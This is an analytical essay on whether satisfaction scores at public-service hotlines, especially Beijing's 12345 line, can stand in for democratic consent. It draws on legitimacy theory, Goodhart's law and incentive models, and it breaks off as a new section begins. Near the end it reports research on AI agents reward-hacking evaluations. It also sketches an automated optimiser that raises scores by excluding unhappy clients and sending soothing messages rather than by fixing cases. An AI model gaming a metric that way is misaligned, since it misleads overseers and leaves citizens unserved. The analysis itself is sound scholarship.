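# Citizen satisfaction scores as a substitute for democratic consent

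## What governments measure and what the numbers are taken to mean

A citizen satisfaction score is the average of people's ratings of a public service or of a single contact with it. Tax offices, hospitals, passport agencies and city hotlines collect these scores, and governments read them alongside leaders' approval ratings, survey questions about trust, and counts of complaints. Officials use these numbers to find faults and judge staff. Some also treat a high score as a sign that people accept how they are governed. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), writing about Beijing's complaints hotline, says good governance should be judged by whether people are satisfied and their problems are solved, rather than by "slogans, procedures or appearances".

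People give or withdraw consent through elections, courts and rights of appeal. Consent here means an act or standing agreement by which people authorise a government, whether or not they like what it does. Whether satisfaction scores could replace these procedures is now a practical question, because AI systems sort citizens' cases, suggest answers and call people back for a rating. A government that wanted to adjust its services continuously in response to the scores would already have most of the tools it needs.

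### The four measures

Satisfaction scores come from two kinds of survey. In a post-transaction survey, an agency sends people a short questionnaire just after they deal with it, so someone who gave up at the first form may never receive one. General population surveys also include people who have not recently used a service. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, asks people to rate their country's administrative services from 0 to 10 and counts 6 or above as satisfied. The OECD's *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust* (2026) reports that 68% of people who had used such a service in the past year were satisfied, as were 61% of people who had not.

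That second figure shows how much of a rating can come from something other than the service. Van de Walle (2018), in *Explaining citizen satisfaction and dissatisfaction with public services*, lists the influences on a rating: how courteous the official was, whether the person got what they came for, what they had expected, and what they think of government in general. OECD analysts explained about a quarter of the variation in overall satisfaction using people's ratings of speed, ease, courtesy and other aspects of their latest contact, together with their demographics, vote and country. Individual survey answers are noisy, so a low figure is not surprising, but the analysts also warn that a faster service might only raise expectations without increasing satisfaction.

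Approval ratings measure public opinion of leaders. Pollsters ask a sample of adults whether they approve or disapprove of the way a president is handling the job, a wording that CNN (2026) traces to Gallup's polls in the Truman years. The single answer covers everything the president does and depends heavily on party loyalty. *Trump’s job approval rating is low by historical standards* (Gracia and Kiley, 2026) reports that Donald Trump's approval was 34% in July 2026 and has averaged 84% among Republicans and 6% among Democrats over his second term. Events also affect ratings. George W. Bush's rating rose from 51% at the start of September 2001 to 86% about three weeks later, after the September 11 attacks, an increase that better public services cannot explain.

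One merit of approval ratings as a check on government is that outsiders usually run the polls, but those outsiders can also stop. Gallup stopped tracking presidential approval in February 2026 after more than eight decades, according to Axios' *Gallup's presidential approval ratings poll is ending after eight decades* (2026), though CNN counted 134 polls by other organisations since the start of Trump's second term.

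Trust questions are broader still. The OECD asks people how much they trust the national government, again from 0 to 10. Across 33 member countries, 40% reported high or moderately high trust and 43% reported low or no trust, according to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026). The United States did not take part, but a nonprofit asked Americans the identical question and found that 27% trusted the federal government, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*. The answers don't show whether the trust is deserved, since a citizen who has followed the government's conduct closely and one who has never thought about it can both answer 8.

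Governments can count complaints without running a survey. Beijing's hotline handled about 25 million requests in 2025, according to CGTN, though that total includes inquiries and suggestions as well as grievances. It covers only people who call, and Van de Walle explains that dissatisfied people might not complain because an official who resents it can apply the rules to the letter, work slowly or lose the file. A falling count is therefore hard to interpret. In China City News' *数智赋能热线提质 党建引领基层善治* (2026), a party official from the city of Shaoyang cites a steep drop in neighbourhood complaints as a sign that communities were settling disputes themselves. That may be true, but the count would also have dropped if residents had stopped calling.

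### From survey to target to automated tuning

Beijing's 12345 hotline for residents is an unusually clear example of how a score becomes a target. Since 2019 the city has run it under a programme called *Jiesu Jiban*, or "Swift Response to Public Complaints".

A satisfaction score begins with a survey. *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system*, by Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, follows one request through the system. A man reported rubbish dumped at a factory gate, and the township office confirmed within minutes that it had received the case. Its staff inspected the site the next day, and village workers cleared the rubbish. A hotline employee then called the man and asked him three scripted questions: whether the department had contacted him, whether it had solved the problem, and how satisfied he was.

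The answers become three percentages, for response, resolution and satisfaction, which feed a dashboard. *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026), based on 42 interviews and more than 60 hours of observation, describes live displays that show leaders at every level how each office is doing. *What is the Trust in Major Government Service Providers dashboard?* describes a public counterpart in the United States, which since June 2024 has let anyone look up which federal services meet a benchmark for trust.

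Careers and budgets then come to depend on the displayed scores. Each month Beijing's party secretary names the ten best and ten worst of 343 streets and towns, whose scores often differ by a few decimal points. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues heard of a street-level party secretary who had to explain a low rank in six interviews within a week. A bureau chief told Li and colleagues that citizen contentment had become "a direct measure of our loyalty". In Washington, a rule from the White House budget office (OMB), *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2025), has major service agencies submit budget requests tied to customer experience.

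The leadership also decides what goes into the score. During the pandemic, Beijing weighted response speed at 40% for requests about COVID-19, compared with 20% for everyday requests. Satisfaction counted for 20% of the score on COVID-19 requests.

The last stage brings in AI, some of which is already in use. Beijing's dispatch software uses the keywords in a complaint to assign it to the responsible offices. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Super Intelligent* (2024), operators see a live transcript of the call with suggested answers beside it, and in 2024 the centre piloted a robot that calls people back to ask whether they are satisfied. Other uses are still being planned or procured. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *采购需求*, a procurement document for 2026, calls for a large language model to draft work orders, infer what callers want and recommend how to handle each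 case. The Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市全面深化“一网通办” 推进政务服务数智化发展行动计划*, a draft plan for 2026 and 2027, includes AI advisers and unobtrusive monitoring of service quality, and lists higher satisfaction among its aims.

The one remaining step would be for a system to try several wordings of a refusal letter, ways of ordering the queue or times for sending the survey, and keep whichever raised the score. Private firms already judge their customer-service models by user satisfaction. The public record describes the parts of such a system at these government hotlines, but not the whole system in use, so fully automated tuning remains a forecast.

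Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, consider a related thought experiment in which AI adjusts tax policy to reduce economic inequality. They argue that such a system would shut out competing political values, but would also force a government to state its goal explicitly, so that people could dispute it. The second point also applies to satisfaction scores, since people can at least dispute a published target.

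### Goodhart's law

A satisfaction score in this role is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks targeted monetary measures and found that the measures no longer tracked inflation as before. Most people know it in Marilyn Strathern's later phrasing, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that training a deep learning model consists of optimising a measure, so the risk is inherent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong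 form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. Where very large gaps are not too rare, the highest-scoring options tend to be those with the largest gaps, and optimisation can become harmful.

The law describes a tendency, and targets often produce real work first. One Beijing district, expecting its usual summer complaints about air conditioners, sent inspectors out in June so that fewer people would call in July. The Beijing Municipal Government cites a rise in the resolution rate from 53% to 94%, and in satisfaction from 65% to 95%, as evidence of the programme's success, and CGTN now puts the two rates at 97.3% and 97.7%. Li and colleagues' fieldwork partly supports this claim, since repairs that once took weeks came to take days. How much of the rise reflects repairs is unclear, because the offices' standing depended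 on the same number throughout. Beijing's 97.7% is also not comparable with the OECD's 68%, because the hotline calls people whose cases it has just handled, while the OECD figure comes from a general survey with no local official's rank at stake.

### Responding to citizens and being open to correction

Suppose a benefits office answers the phone quickly, explains its forms kindly and pays most people on time, and its clients rate it highly. It then wrongly stops a woman's payments. The staff reply within the hour and apologize, but none of them has the authority to reverse the decision, and no court or tribunal will hear her case. The office is responsive, and its score may barely change, but she lacks contestability, a secure ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if the challenge is good.

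Correctability is a wider property that belongs to a whole state. A state is correctable if its citizens can change its decisions, rules and rulers against its wishes. A merely responsive state may do everything its citizens ask for as long as it is willing, but a satisfaction survey taken during that time will not show what would happen if it became unwilling.

People seem to distinguish between satisfaction with services and political influence when asked about both. While 68% of recent users are satisfied with administrative services, the OECD found that only 31% believe that people like them have a say in what government does. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* reports that 39% thought it likely that a policy would change if a majority opposed it, and 41% thought it unlikely. These are impressions from countries where voters do remove governments,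 so they cannot show that citizens there have no way to correct their government. They do show that many people doubt their influence even where most users are satisfied with services.

Beijing has the opposite profile. Its scores are very high, and residents can use its hotline to get a street lamp mended and damage a local official's ranking, but not to overturn policy. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues borrow the phrase "responsiveness without accountability" for this system, in which local officials answer only to their superiors. Hotline staff class some demands as "unreasonable requests", including those that conflict with policy, such as challenges to school admissions or to the demolition of illegal buildings. Local offices must still investigate these cases and write reports.

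Ma (2026), a professor of government at Peking University, sees the hotline more favourably, as a form of democratic participation. His best evidence is that complaints shape policy. For instance, the city added a shortage of charging points for electric bicycles to a monthly programme of citywide fixes. That is real influence, but the city's leaders choose which complaints to take up. Li and colleagues, who are far from hostile to the reform, describe complaints as a signal that lets the leadership easily monitor its own subordinates.

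### Why governments want these numbers

Satisfaction scores appeal to governments in large part because they are a cheap way to monitor local offices. Before the reform, senior officials in Beijing could not afford to check millions of small jobs. One resident called for two weeks about a blocked storm drain, and the local office acted only when the story spread on social media. Residents now do the checking every day, whereas an election comes once in several years and combines every issue into a single vote.

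Governments also collect these numbers from people whom elections miss. People's Daily (2026) notes that a telephone line serves old people who do not go online, and Beijing's takes calls in eight foreign languages, so foreign residents who cannot vote can still report a broken pipe. Even Van de Walle, who lists the many things that distort a satisfaction rating, considers it a useful warning that something may be wrong. A government that ignored this information would serve its citizens worse.

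### The evidence and its reach

Whether the same numbers could stand in for consent is first a question for political theory, which can clarify what approval would have to do to authorise a government but not how often officials confuse approval with consent. Models of incentives show when pressure to raise a score must make it a worse measure of quality, if their assumptions hold. Surveys matched with service records are the best source on how closely satisfaction follows quality in ordinary conditions. Experiments on citizens can then isolate what changes a rating, though mostly with low stakes and over short periods. Audits of real target regimes, including the English health service's, show what managers did when their jobs depended on a figure. Complaint records cover only the people who complained. Experiments on AI systems trained to win approval come closest to automated tuning, but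 they take place in laboratories rather than ministries. Forecasts of a state that pleases its citizens while escaping their correction have to combine all of this evidence, and no single experiment could confirm them.

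## Approval, consent and the power to contest as grounds of legitimacy

A government is legitimate if it has the right, not just the power, to make people obey it. Consent theorists trace that right to the agreement of the governed, while other philosophers trace it to the good a government does or to the control citizens have over it. A high satisfaction score would mean something different on each view.

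Many social scientists follow Max Weber in calling a regime legitimate when its subjects believe it has a right to rule, and researchers can ask about that belief directly in a survey. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the philosopher A. John Simmons objects that "legitimate" should describe the state rather than its subjects' attitudes. By legitimacy he means a state's exclusive right to impose duties on people, to have them comply, and to use force when they do not. His sense is the relevant one here because a government that offered satisfaction scores in place of elections would be claiming a right to rule. The scores would be a poor measure of legitimacy even in Weber's sense, since people living under a military occupation can think the occupiers run the passport office well without believing they have a right to rule.

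### Consent in Locke, Hume and Simmons

The best-known consent theory is in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Locke argued that people are naturally free and equal, so no one can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. Each person must consent to join a political society, and from then on the majority decides for everyone in it. Locke thought a society that required unanimity would collapse at once, because illness, business and differences of opinion would always keep some people from agreeing. A citizen can therefore lose every vote and still have consented to the way the society makes its decisions.

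Since few people ever make an express agreement of this kind, Locke added tacit consent. Anyone who owns or uses any part of a government's territory, even by lodging for a week or travelling on the highway, consents to obey its laws for as long as they do so. This is a very loose idea of consent, but it still does not depend on contentment, so a miserable lodger consents as much as a delighted one. Locke also held that only an express promise can make someone a member of a society. Living quietly under its laws and enjoying their protection is not enough, just as a long stay in a family's house does not make a guest a subject of that family.

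David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation rather than agreement, and that most subjects believe they owe obedience by birth. Someone who believes he has no choice cannot be making one by staying where he is. A peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot really leave. Hume compares him to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who would have to leap into the ocean to escape the captain's authority.

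Two of Hume's examples bear closely on satisfaction data. He imagines a usurper whose troops keep such good order that for ten or a dozen years nobody revolts or even murmurs. Hume says the people have not consented, because they abhor him in their hearts and live under him from necessity. An official who treats a low complaint count as consent makes the mistake Hume describes. Hume also recalls that people across the Roman world were extremely grateful to Augustus for an authority he had established by violence. Their approval was real, but nobody had given Augustus the right to rule. Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government where it exists, but he thought it so rare that obedience needed some other basis. He based obedience instead on society's inability to survive without government.

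Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, made the consent theory more exact but concluded that it applies to hardly anyone. To consent, he argues, is to give another person a right to act where only you were free to act before, and you can do this only intentionally and voluntarily. Silence can sometimes count as consent, as when a chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks whether anyone objects, and hears nothing. But it counts only if people know that someone is asking for their consent and know how, and until when, they can object. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not bring terrible consequences, so the board's silence would not be consent if the chairman required objectors to cut off an arm.

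A satisfaction survey does badly on Simmons's conditions for consent. Nobody tells the callers who answer Beijing's scripted questions that saying "satisfied" will authorise anything, so their answers cannot authorise anything. Fear of a resentful official can also keep people quiet. A government could meet all the conditions by asking people whether they authorise it to go on ruling, giving them time to answer, and protecting those who refuse, but it would then be holding a referendum rather than a satisfaction survey.

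Voting also rarely meets Simmons's standard for consent. He thinks the average voter registers and votes with little awareness of taking part in anything, and with no intention of consenting to the government's authority. He concludes that consent binds only a tiny minority in most modern states. This weakens the argument that elections are better than surveys because voters consent and survey respondents do not. If hardly anyone has consented in the strict sense under either arrangement, anything citizens would lose if a government replaced elections with surveys must be something other than consent.

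### Government by the people and for the people

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided the usual arguments for democratic rule into two kinds. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, comes from citizens' preferences deciding what the government does. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, comes from the government solving problems its citizens share. Scharpf's terms became common in arguments about the European Union, which draws its authority partly from an elected parliament and partly from its member governments. According to Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's defenders used output legitimacy to argue that successes such as the common market could make up for voters' weak influence over it.

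Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput, her term for what happens between input and output. A government has throughput legitimacy if it makes and applies its rules effectively and openly, answers for what it does, includes the people affected and listens to organised interests. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, considers throughput indispensable but says it cannot replace input or output.

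A satisfaction score belongs mostly with output, since it averages people's own estimates of what they got. A complaints line adds some throughput, because it obliges officials to hear from residents. A survey respondent rates the service he has received, but does not choose between policies or the people who make them. This weakens the argument that feedback also adds input because a government that adjusted its services to it every day would follow people's preferences more closely than most parliaments do. Engel, describing input legitimacy in a democracy, says that the government must be open to change, including the ruling party's loss of office.

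Scharpf (2009) also explains that people are more willing to comply with decisions they dislike when they believe the government is legitimate. Political scientists call this willingness "losers' consent". A government therefore needs legitimacy mainly with people who are dissatisfied, since those who got what they wanted have little reason to resist. If 90% of applicants like how a planning office treated them, we still know almost nothing about whether the other 10% accept its refusals as binding.

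### The kindly master

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019), the Princeton political philosopher Philip Pettit describes a wholly benevolent master who lets his slave do whatever the slave wants. The slave can do so only while the master is willing, because the master could interfere at any time. Pettit calls this power to interfere at will domination, and a master has it even if he never uses it. The subject of a benevolent dictator is likewise "a lucky slave, to be sure, but still a slave". The slave in Pettit's example might truthfully give his master the highest satisfaction score and still be dominated.

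Pettit has held for decades that freedom means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) defines freedom this way, and *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) traces the idea to the Romans, who used the word *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on a master.

In one of his historical examples, the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act in 1766 after the American colonists complained about it. By the standards of Beijing's complaints hotline, Parliament had resolved the case. But it also passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed full power to make laws binding the colonies. This enraged the colonists because it meant that they enjoyed their relief only by Parliament's favour.

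Pettit concludes that no benefit, however large, is enough to make a state legitimate. Citizens must share equally in controlling what the state does, and have enough control that nobody has grounds for resentment when it passes a law they oppose. He wants power divided among several authorities that check one another and that the people can challenge both at and between elections. Political theorists call this arrangement contestatory democracy. In return, citizens of a legitimate state must fight laws they oppose through elections, courts, the press, demonstrations or civil disobedience, without trying to overthrow the regime. The state can expect this of them only if those routes exist. The woman whose benefits office wrongly stopped her payments has no such route. Pettit also means actual control, which people can lack even when they feel in control and tell an experimenter so.

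Pettit also considers rule by a robot that has no will of its own and does everything citizens might wish, which is close to a government that adjusts to satisfaction scores. He dismisses it partly because, he argues, no robot could keep the law up to date as technology, culture and people's sense of their own interests changed. That prediction is a weak reason to dismiss the idea now that software can continuously question people and adjust to their answers. His other objection would apply even to a perfect robot. Somebody has to decide to install it, and citizens need some way to decide whether to keep it. Otherwise, later generations would live under the will of whoever installed it.

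Some may object that a kindly master's power is wrong only because he might turn cruel. If so, a reliable enough ruler would be no worse than an elected one. Pettit answers that even virtuous rulers can lose their virtue or fail to act on it on a bad day, and that power tends to corrupt. This is a good argument against trusting human beings with unchecked power, but it is less decisive against someone who cares only about risk and thinks a small one acceptable. Elections do not end dependence, since a permanent minority still relies on the majority's restraint. That is one reason to want courts and rights of appeal as well as a vote.

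### From "citizens are satisfied" to "citizens consent"

If Simmons is right, an honest survey showing that nearly everyone is satisfied with the government's services would not show that citizens consent to the government. People use "consent" for both an attitude of approval and an act that gives someone a right, and he blames much of the confusion in this field on mixing them up. Approval alone creates no rights or duties. I may admire the way my neighbour gardens without having let him dig up my lawn, and I may dislike the gardener I hired but still owe him his fee.

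At best, satisfaction is evidence that people would consent if someone asked them. Simmons accepts that an act can suggest that a person would consent, but insists that the act is still not consent. A surgeon who performs an optional operation without asking cannot excuse herself by showing that the patient would probably have agreed. The evidence is also weak, because someone's satisfaction with a passport clerk is little indication of whether they would authorise the government to tax, police and imprison people.

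The satisfaction may also rest on adapted preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes a mostly unconscious process in which people stop wanting what they cannot have. Unlike preference shaping, this process does not require anyone to intend it. A man who has never known a clinic to open on time may sincerely call a three-hour wait perfectly good service. Hume described something similar in politics, where a nation gradually becomes accustomed to treating a family of usurpers as its rightful princes.

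Officials could easily misuse this idea by dismissing any stated preference they dislike as adaptation. Some adaptation is also sensible, as when an old man takes up walking because he can no longer run. Elster offers a partial test. If people were free to do otherwise and still want what they have, a lack of options cannot explain their preference. On this test, satisfaction deserves more weight where citizens can compare services, appeal decisions or vote for another party than where they have never had an alternative. Applying the test requires knowing what choices people have, which satisfaction surveys do not usually cover.

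Bernard Williams raised a different worry, that a government may itself have produced the approval it points to. Under his "critical theory principle", people's acceptance of a justification does not count in favour of a power if that same power produced the acceptance, as in indoctrination. Simmons similarly objects that if attitudes defined legitimacy, a state could raise its own legitimacy by mind control. Governments do try to influence how people see them. Engel calls this perception management a classic task of government and expects officials to use AI for it, especially by tailoring information to each person.

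If read too broadly, though, the principle would rule out nearly all political support, including support that a government has earned. When a township office clears a heap of rubbish and the neighbours are pleased, the office's power has caused their approval. Williams suggested asking whether people would still accept the arrangement if they understood how they had come to accept it. The neighbours would, because they already know that the office cleared the rubbish. People who rated an agency highly because it surveyed them just after their refund might reconsider if they learned that it never sent surveys after a refusal. The principle therefore discredits only some satisfaction, and identifying which requires facts about how each government got its ratings.

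### The case for judging governments by results

These objections all assume that a government's right to rule comes from consent or something like it, which some philosophers deny. Richard Arneson argues that when democracy is legitimate, it is because it gives people better lives over time than any feasible alternative would. A vote gives a person some power over others, and he thinks nobody has a basic right to such power, so giving everyone a vote must be justified by its results. In his view, if another system reliably produced better results, we should choose it instead.

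Joseph Raz reached a related position from a general theory of authority. As Himma (2006) explains Raz's view in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, an authority is justified to the extent that people do what they have reason to do more often by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Food-safety rules are a plausible example, since few shoppers can test meat for bacteria. The usual reply, reflected in Himma's title, is that knowing better does not give anyone a right to give orders. Simmons makes the same distinction for states, arguing that a kind of state can be well worth having even if no particular state has acquired a right over particular people. He illustrates this with Robert Nozick's theory, under which even a state that protected everyone and took nothing extra would lack legitimacy if it had imposed itself entirely by force.

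Daniel Bell's *The China Model* (2015) applies the results-based view to a real country, defending an idealised version of China's political meritocracy in which officials rise by showing ability and good character. Supporters of performance legitimacy say that such a government earns its right to rule through growth, order and competent services. Their best argument is that elected politicians have strong reasons to please today's voters and weak ones to protect future generations or foreigners, who cannot vote, while officials with secure careers could plan for decades. Pettit answers Bell with the argument against virtuous rulers, that citizens would still depend on the officials staying virtuous. In practice, someone must also be able to say when performance has collapsed, because a government whose right to rule depends on performance should then lose that right. In Bell's system, the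 officials would largely be judging themselves.

Even if Arneson or Bell were entirely right, satisfaction scores would not be a source of legitimacy. Arneson cares about how well people's lives go, and Bell about how well officials govern, so a score would matter to them only as evidence of those things. If an agency's score rose while its services got worse, anyone who judges legitimacy by results would have to say that the agency had become less legitimate.

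The view most favourable to satisfaction data holds that citizens' support matters in its own right. Song, in *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, argues that citizens can make a state legitimate by affirming it, which asks less of them than consent. This avoids the conclusion that almost no state is legitimate because almost nobody has consented. But people affirm a state when they endorse its rule over them, and most satisfaction surveys cover waiting times and courtesy. A government that took this view seriously would have to ask citizens whether they endorse the state's rule, and they would have to be free to say no.

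Some evidence also suggests that ordinary people value a say mainly for what it gets them. Engel describes a laboratory experiment, run with Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale, in which participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax. The tax went to one of ten organisations, chosen at random unless participants paid for a system that gave them some influence over the choice. The more influence a system gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most of them also believed, correctly, that the others would choose organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted influence so that they could send the money where they wanted it to go. The participants were mostly students, and only a small donation was at stake. Even so, people who value the vote for what it gets them have good reason to keep it, because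 a satisfaction survey would be no substitute if the government began to perform badly.

### Are elections satisfaction polls?

The most damaging objection to this contrast between voting and rating comes from research on how people vote. In what political scientists call retrospective voting, people reward the government when times have been good and punish it when they have been bad. If most people vote this way, an election is itself a one-question satisfaction survey held every few years.

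Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), argue that elections are a poor measure of what citizens think of their government. They found that American voters judge presidents mainly by income growth in the months before the election and largely forget the years before that. They also found that voters punish governments for bad weather, and estimate that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. Their most famous claim is that Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey's beach communities in 1916 because sharks had killed swimmers there that summer, though other researchers have disputed the statistics. A well-run satisfaction survey looks better in nearly every respect, since it can cover each service separately, be repeated several times a year, and include people who never vote. If the point of an election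 is to learn what citizens think of their government, the survey should replace it.

Elections show what citizens think, but they also force losing governments to leave office, however foolish the voters' reasons. A government that does badly in a survey can carry on. A president voted out because of a drought has perhaps been treated unjustly, but he has still lost office, and his successors know that they can lose it too. Achen and Bartels themselves count regular turnover and wide agreement about who should govern among the benefits of elections.

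This reply fails wherever a government cannot be voted out because it counts the votes dishonestly or bans its serious rivals. It also offers individual voters very little, since one vote almost never decides an election. Citizens can dismiss a government only together, and a group that the majority dislikes may never get to do so. The woman whose benefits stopped would not get her money back by voting, which is why contestability needs tribunals with the authority to reverse decisions. The reply would be weaker still if, as some forecasters expect, states come to need their citizens' work and taxes less, since defeated rulers would then have less to fear from refusing to leave office.

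A government could also let survey results remove officials from office. Beijing's hotline rankings already work a little like this for street-level officials, but callers cannot threaten the city's leaders. A constitution could go further and require the national government to resign whenever its rating in a random sample fell below half, with an independent body running the survey. That system would be strange, with no rival candidates, but its citizens would have real power over their rulers. Who can remove the government, and whether the government can stop them, matter more than whether people use a ballot or a questionnaire.

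### What argument alone can settle

Even if most citizens are satisfied with their government, it does not follow that most consent to it. Augustus's subjects are a clear counterexample, because they were grateful for his rule but had not consented to it. One counterexample is enough to show that satisfaction does not imply consent, so more or better surveys would not change this conclusion.

Satisfaction could still be a fairly good guide to what people would authorise, even though it is not itself authorisation. Its reliability probably varies from place to place. Where voters can dismiss the government, courts can reverse its decisions and an outside body runs the survey, high satisfaction is reasonable evidence that people would keep the government they have. Beijing's score is harder to interpret, because it may combine callers who are pleased with a repair and callers who have learned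 to expect little. Philosophers can explain why this difference matters, but estimating how many callers are in each group requires evidence about what affects the scores.

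## How a score comes apart from what it measures

A satisfaction score can be a fair guide to a service for years and become a poor one once somebody's job depends on it. The American psychologist Donald Campbell described this problem in the 1970s, in what is now called Campbell's law. The more people use a social statistic to make decisions, he argued, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was American police forces under pressure to solve a high share of crimes. Some kept the share up by not recording complaints until they had solved them.

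Campbell expected that if governments judged local services by opinion surveys, local political organisations would campaign for particular answers and find some equivalent of stuffing the ballot box. He thought elections were vulnerable too. People in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and money depended on the vote. His law therefore does not by itself favour elections over surveys, but it does suggest that a survey with the same consequences as an election would need the same safeguards.

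### A benefits office with 100 clients

Suppose a benefits office serves 60 of its 100 clients well and the other 40 badly. The first group rates it 5 out of 5 and the second rates it 2, so the mean score is (60 × 5 + 40 × 2) / 100, or 3.8.

The manager could repair ten of the bad cases, so that those clients also give a 5. The mean would rise to 4.1, with each repair adding 0.03.

Alternatively, the manager could survey only people whose cases are complete. If 20 of the badly served clients are still waiting for a decision, the survey leaves them out, and the mean of the remaining 80 ratings is (60 × 5 + 20 × 2) / 80, or 4.25. No client is better off, but the manager would have had to repair 15 cases to get the same score from the original survey.

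The office then adds a soothing automated message, which lifts the ratings of the 20 badly served clients still in the survey from 2 to 3. The mean rises to 4.5, a level that would otherwise have taken 24 repairs to reach.

| What the office does | Clients in the survey | Mean rating | Clients with good service, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 3.8 | 60 |
| Repairs 10 bad cases | 100 | 4.1 | 70 |
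| Surveys only completed cases | 80 | 4.25 | 60 |
| Surveys only completed cases and sends the message | 80 | 4.5 | 60 |

An optimiser is any person or program that keeps choosing whatever raises the score. If it is rewarded for the score, it will choose the survey rule and the message over the ten repairs because they raise the mean further. They probably also cost less, since a repair takes staff time, while the rule is a setting in the survey software and the message is a paragraph of text.

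The survey rule also weakens the reason to fix cases later. Under the original survey, resolving a waiting case raised the mean by 0.03. Under the new rule, it adds one more rating of 5 to a sample that already averages 4.25, which raises the mean by less than 0.01. If the office finished the case badly and the client gave it a 2, the mean would fall, so the manager would do better to leave a difficult case open.

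The message can fairly be seen as a small improvement in service rather than a trick, because it explains the delay truthfully and people care how officials treat them. But those 20 clients still have the problem they came with.

None of these averages contains any information about appeals. If the office closed its appeals desk and reassigned the desk's staff to write soothing messages, its score would probably go up.

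### Why rewards draw effort from unmeasured work

Economists worked out the general problem long before anyone used AI to run a survey. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of them. The employee chooses how much effort *t* to put into each task, at a personal cost *C*. The employer pays a bonus at rate α for measured performance. For each task *i*, the employee does best by working up to the point where

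αᵢ = Cᵢ(t)

Here Cᵢ is the employee's cost of a little more effort on that task. The employee earns no bonus for a task nobody can measure, so they stop as soon as extra work on it becomes a burden.

Suppose task 1 is dealing with clients pleasantly, which the satisfaction score measures, and task 2 is deciding their cases correctly, which it does not. The best bonus for task 1 is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − (C₁₂)²/C₂₂)]

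B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much harder it gets as the employee does more of the other. The denominator adjusts for risk, where r is how much the employee dislikes risk and σ₁² is the amount of random error in the score.

The top line matters most here. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should reduce the bonus to account for the correct decisions the bonus would displace. If correct decisions are valuable enough, the best bonus is zero or negative. But a clerk who studies a file closely enough to explain it well may also decide it better. In that case, C₁₂ is negative and a larger bonus makes sense.

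Holmstrom and Milgrom then consider an employee who cares about total effort but not which task it goes to. If the unmeasured task is essential, they prove that the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for someone indifferent to risk. On a fixed wage, this employee will still do some work and is willing to divide it as the employer asks. Any bonus, however small, moves all the effort to the measured task. Their example is a builder whose client can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. A satisfaction survey partly reverses this, since it measures courtesy but can miss a wrong decision that the client can't recognise.

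Few clerks would abandon half their job for a tiny bonus, so this result is best read as a limiting case, but the general problem doesn't depend on it. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that pay tied to something other than the employer's objective generally fails to produce the best effort, again even when the employee is indifferent to risk.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same model to AI agents. They assume that an agent follows its evaluation to a degree λ, between 0 and 1, and otherwise follows its designer's real aims. If the evaluation gives a quality weight *r* and the designer gives it weight *w*, the agent treats that quality as worth λr/w + (1 − λ) times its true value. If the evaluation omits the quality, *r* is zero and the multiplier is 1 − λ. Suppose λ is one half, and a satisfaction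 score gives pleasantness twice the weight the government would but omits the right to appeal. The agent then treats pleasantness as worth one and a half times its true value and the right to appeal as worth half of its true value.

Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation omits, and they call this a structural inevitability. But in their model each unit of effort improves only one quality. That excludes the case of the clerk who studies the file, where rewarding one task also helps the other.

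### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The multitask model explains why effort shifts, but a score can also mislead when nobody has changed their behaviour. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

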